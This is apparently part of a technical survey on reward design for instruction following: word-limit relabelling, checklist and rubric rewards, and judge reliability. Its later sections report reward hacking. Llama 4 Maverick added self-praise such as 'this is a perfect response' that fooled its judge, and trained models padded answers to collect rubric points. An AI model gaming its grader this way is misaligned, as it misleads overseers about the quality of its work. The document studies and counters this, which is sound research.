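Suppose a labeller preferred a 120-word explanation of inflation to a 31-word one. If the prompt sets a limit of 130 words, the longer explanation is still preferred, but if the limit is 74 words, the shorter one is. The same two texts get opposite labels only because the limit in the prompt changed.

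In the invented example from an earlier section, learning about word limits raised a reward model's accuracy by only three percentage points, but here the gain is much larger. The longer answer had won in 1,894 of the 2,977 usable pairs. Across those pairs and the 5,954 new examples, always picking the longer answer matches the label 42% of the time, always picking the shorter one 58%, and picking the longer one unless it breaks the limit 76%.

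The team trained four Llama models with DPO, with and without the new examples. They tested them on 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with a length limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically.

| Ordinary DPO → DPO with word limits | Answers over the limit | Win rate with limits | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
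| Llama-2-70B base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 8.6% → 9.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 7.8% → 7.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 25.8% → 22.7% |

Most of the rise in win rates came from fewer automatic losses for exceeding the length limit. Among answers that kept to the limit, the Llama-2-70B base model won about 13.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 14.6% with the new data. The training taught the models to keep to the limit but did not make their short answers clearly better or worse.

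A length penalty helped much less. With the strongest version of length-regularised DPO the team tried, the Llama-2-70B base model still exceeded the limit 45% of the time. When the team cut every limit to a tenth, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them. The one trained on word limits broke fewer than 10%, although few of its training examples had limits that short.

The paper slightly overstates its case in reporting no degradation on ordinary prompts, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost three points, and Llama-2-70B-Chat lost nearly three on the length-controlled score. On those prompts, two of the models wrote longer answers than before and two wrote shorter ones, so the training didn't simply make them terse.

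The experiment used only maximum length limits in one fixed wording, so it doesn't cover instructions like "at least 500 words" or "keep it brief". The relabelling also ignores quality, so a tight limit can turn a losing answer like "Inflation is when things inflate" into the winner.

### From an instruction to a checklist

A checklist can cover the explanation as well as the word count. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method with five steps:

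1. Take an instruction from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and have several small models answer it.
2. Show the instruction and the answers to a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It lists the ways an answer could fail as yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance weight from 0 to 100.
3. Have the model in training write two answers. The larger model scores each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the average of 25 such scores counts. If a program can check the question exactly, the larger model writes one, and its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
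4. Combine the scores *s* using the weights *w*: total = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.
5. Keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and train on them with DPO, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one.

The team built checklists for 130,000 instructions and compared this method with other ways of labelling the pairs:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
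|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Pairs labelled by a Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Pairs labelled by the same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Pairs labelled with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it used the same judge without the checklist, and every score was lower. The reward model did best on the two benchmarks that measure general preference but lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench. The title's claim therefore holds for following instructions, but not for winning comparisons on AlpacaEval. InFoBench and FollowBench also score answers against lists of requirements, which may favour a model trained on checklists. Strict IFEval scores hardly moved.

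Showing the larger model some flawed answers before it wrote the checklists affected the results. When the larger model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the trained model scored 72.8 on FollowBench, and its strict IFEval score fell to 69.5.

Some checklist items went beyond what the user had asked for. In early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the team added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information. One checklist printed in the paper also includes an item on whether the text is concise, with a weight of 75, although the user had only asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. A generated checklist can thus reintroduce a general preference about length that the user never expressed.

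The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring all the answers took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### Scoring one prompt

For the prompt "Explain inflation in plain language in under 50 words, and give the Bank of England's target rate," a checklist might have four items: the answer explains inflation (weight 100), gives the target as 2% (100), has fewer than 50 words (100) and uses plain language (50).

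A good answer needs only 27 words: "Inflation is a general rise in prices, so the same money buys less over time. The Bank of England aims to keep it at 2% a year." The table compares it with three flawed answers. The middle columns show three ways of combining the same verdicts. One is the weighted average, one gives half the reward for passing all the code checks and half for passing all the judge's checks, and one rewards only a perfect answer. The last column shows the results when the prompt has no word limit.

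| | Item it fails | Weighted average | Half code, half judge | All or nothing | Weighted average, no limit in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27-word answer | None | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A clear 120-word answer | Word limit | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Inflation is when things inflate. The target is 2%." | Explanation | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A short answer full of jargon | Plain language | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |

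With the limit, the short answer beats the long one. Without it, the two tie, so the reward has no general preference for brevity.

The result depends on the list being complete. If nobody writes down "explains inflation", the empty answer gets full marks under all three schemes.

It also depends on accurate checks. Suppose a judge that can't count gives the 120-word answer 60 out of 100 for keeping to the limit, while the program gives it 0. Averaging the two, as in step 3 above, gives 30 and raises the answer's total from 0.71 to 0.80. For a word limit, only the program's score should be used. Averaging makes more sense where a generated program might be wrong, and on FollowBench, combining programs with the judge beat using either alone.

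### Code for some constraints, a reasoning model for the rest

VerIF, the method in *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), divides the checks more cleanly. Programs check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks everything else, such as style. The reward is the average of two scores. One is 1 if the answer meets every constraint that the programs check, and the other is 1 if it meets every constraint that the model checks.

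The team created training prompts by taking existing answers and having a model write constraints that each answer already satisfied. This avoids most impossible combinations of constraints. The resulting 22,000 instructions have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge.

They trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 with GRPO and then removed parts of the reward:

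| | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Full VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning model checks everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Reasoning model only, ignoring code-checkable constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only, ignoring the rest | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in place of QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

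The code-only reward did worst. It had the lowest score even on IFEval, where code does all the scoring, and it lowered the score on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types, below the starting model's. Rewarding only what a program can check neglects most of what these prompts ask for. The judge's quality also mattered. Using a judge more than twice the size of QwQ-32B, but without its reasoning, led to lower scores on all three benchmarks.

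Having the reasoning model do every check lowered scores by only two to three points. This is surprising, because in the team's pilot test the model was much worse than code at picking which of two answers met a length, format or keyword constraint (31.5% against 60.6%). A judge that makes many errors can still be a useful training signal if its errors don't all favour the same kind of answer.

VerIF avoided the drop in chat quality that followed IF-RLVR, raising the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. But Peng and colleagues started from a model without preference tuning, so its chat quality was already low. Their other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fell slightly from 16.6 to 15.5. Running VerIF on the preference-tuned Tülu would be a fairer test.

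Checking responses with QwQ-32B took about 80% of the training time, so Peng and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter checker on its verdicts. The smaller checker ran on one GPU instead of eight, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### AdvancedIF and its training method

He, Li and colleagues (2025) paid experts to write the criteria for their *AdvancedIF* benchmark, instead of having models write them as in the methods so far. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations, and the expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria. It covers complicated single prompts, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts. An answer passes only if OpenAI's o3-mini judges that it meets every criterion. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 51.4%.

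The team, mostly at Meta, then used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick. Experts couldn't write a rubric for every training prompt, so the team tuned one copy of the model on a few thousand expert rubrics to write new ones. Tuning raised the copy's F1 score from 0.639 to 0.790. F1 combines the share of the copy's criteria that matched the experts' with the share of the experts' criteria that the copy found. The copy still missed some criteria the experts thought necessary or added some they hadn't included.

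The team trained a second copy as the judge. They first trained it on about 5,000 prompts with experts' verdicts and reasons, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

Training against this judge raised the AdvancedIF pass rate from 51.4% to 58.1% and the score on MultiChallenge, another multi-turn test, from 37.4 to 40.3. IFEval stayed at about 90. The gains are solid for instructions that mix tone, length and structure. But the judge used to measure them was no more accurate than the one used in training, so some of the improvement could come from errors the two judges share.

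### All or nothing, or partial credit

He et al. gave a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, and their model scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF. When they rewarded the fraction of criteria met instead, the score was 53.6. The paper reports 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, although the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8. All-or-nothing training has an advantage on this benchmark because the benchmark also gives no partial credit.

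As with IntentCheck, the strict reward only works on prompts that the policy sometimes gets right. If a rubric has seven criteria and the policy meets each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, an answer passes all seven 2.8% of the time, and 63% of groups of 16 answers contain no passing answer. If the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, about 2% of groups contain no passing answer.

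Partial credit always gives some signal, but it lets easy criteria make up for hard ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how harmful that can be. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, adding up the points for each criterion, and then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score the answers in two ways. *Coverage* measured how well they met detailed rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* measured how well they met separate criteria doctors wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

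| Qwen3-4B on medical questions | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, with partial credit in each | 35.1 | 36.3 |
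| Everything in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

With the ordinary sum as the reward, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

Shortening the answers hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The last two rows suggest that strictness isn't the main factor. Partial credit within each group of criteria worked about as well as none, and treating the whole rubric as one item gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the training groups. A sensible compromise is therefore to use a few groups of related criteria. For the inflation prompt, one group could cover the explanation and the target rate, and another could cover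 the word limit and the plain language.

No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, because group scores are still added together, so extra material still earns points. The untrained model isn't clearly better overall, though, since its short, cautious answers missed most of what the detailed rubrics required. Under the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

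The team found the flaw without training anything, by editing the untrained model's medical answers and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Any team could run the same test on a rubric for short answers by padding good answers and removing the main point from others.

### Lenient judges

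A complete rubric still fails if the judge gives credit too easily. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

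Before training, only about 10% of the weak judge's medical verdicts were false passes, as measured against the panel's majority vote. This low rate was a poor guide to whether the judge was good enough to train with, because training pushed the model toward the answers the judge wrongly passed, as it does with a learned reward model.

The false passes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. A criterion such as "is short and uses plain language" can lead to the first mistake, so it is safer to split it in two. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

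### Missing criteria

Even the strong judge's medical run produced worse answers by another measure. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric to compare answers, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues point to the content of the rubrics, which gave about 90% of the weight to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors or things it should leave out. Listing facts worth mentioning is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or misleading. A rubric like this recreates length bias, since each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion.

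*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, and its experiment is better evidence of a cause because it changed only how the criteria were combined. But most of the loss remained after regrouping, so missing criteria probably matter as well. Neither study used prompts that asked for a short answer. A word limit in the rubric would at least penalize padding, although it would be only one of many items in the sum.

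Generated rubrics can leave out even what the user plainly stated. *C2* (2026) labels errors in generated rubrics, and its categories include omitted key constraints, irrelevant criteria and contradictory criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting a rubric it wrote itself can write a few trivial criteria and satisfy those.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends including criteria that penalize common or serious errors and giving factual correctness more weight than style. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for finding and fixing a rubric's defects before training starts. Either approach takes less work than discovering a rubric's flaws from a finished model.

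### Answers written to please the grader

A model can also address the judge directly. He et al. report that in their early runs at Meta, Llama 4 Maverick added lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, and the judge accepted these claims. In one example, a teacher asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model followed each joke with a note listing the requirements it met, then kept revising the set.

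Meta added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without odd artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other required a complete last sentence. He et al. say this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with examples and report no rates. The criteria also target a trick the team had already seen, so they offer little protection against new ones.

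Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately rewarded self-praise to measure the damage. They trained Qwen3-4B on the VerIF instructions and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. The model's score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it 8.5, so a team that relied on that win rate would have picked the model that was worse at following instructions.

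Self-praise took hold only after about 480 training steps, whereas a planted preference for certain words took about 120. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, so the ordinary reward helped to reinforce them. Self-praising answers were less likely to be good, which slowed their spread at first. A short trial run could easily end before an exploit of this kind takes hold.

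### Changing the rubric during training, or stopping in time

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then not rewarded every time. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

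In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers separately. On science questions, the scores from Sonnet peaked at 67.5 without dropout and averaged 50.4 over the last third of training. With 50% dropout, they peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4. On medical questions, dropout raised the late average only from 28.2 to 30.1.

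Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the peaks were nearly the same with and without it, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more. Dropout is also poorly suited to a constraint the user stated, such as a word limit, because an answer that is too long can still get a full score in the steps that ignore the limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal for training that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its system prompt, then measure the per-token likelihood it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. In all four main runs, these two points were within 100 steps of each other.
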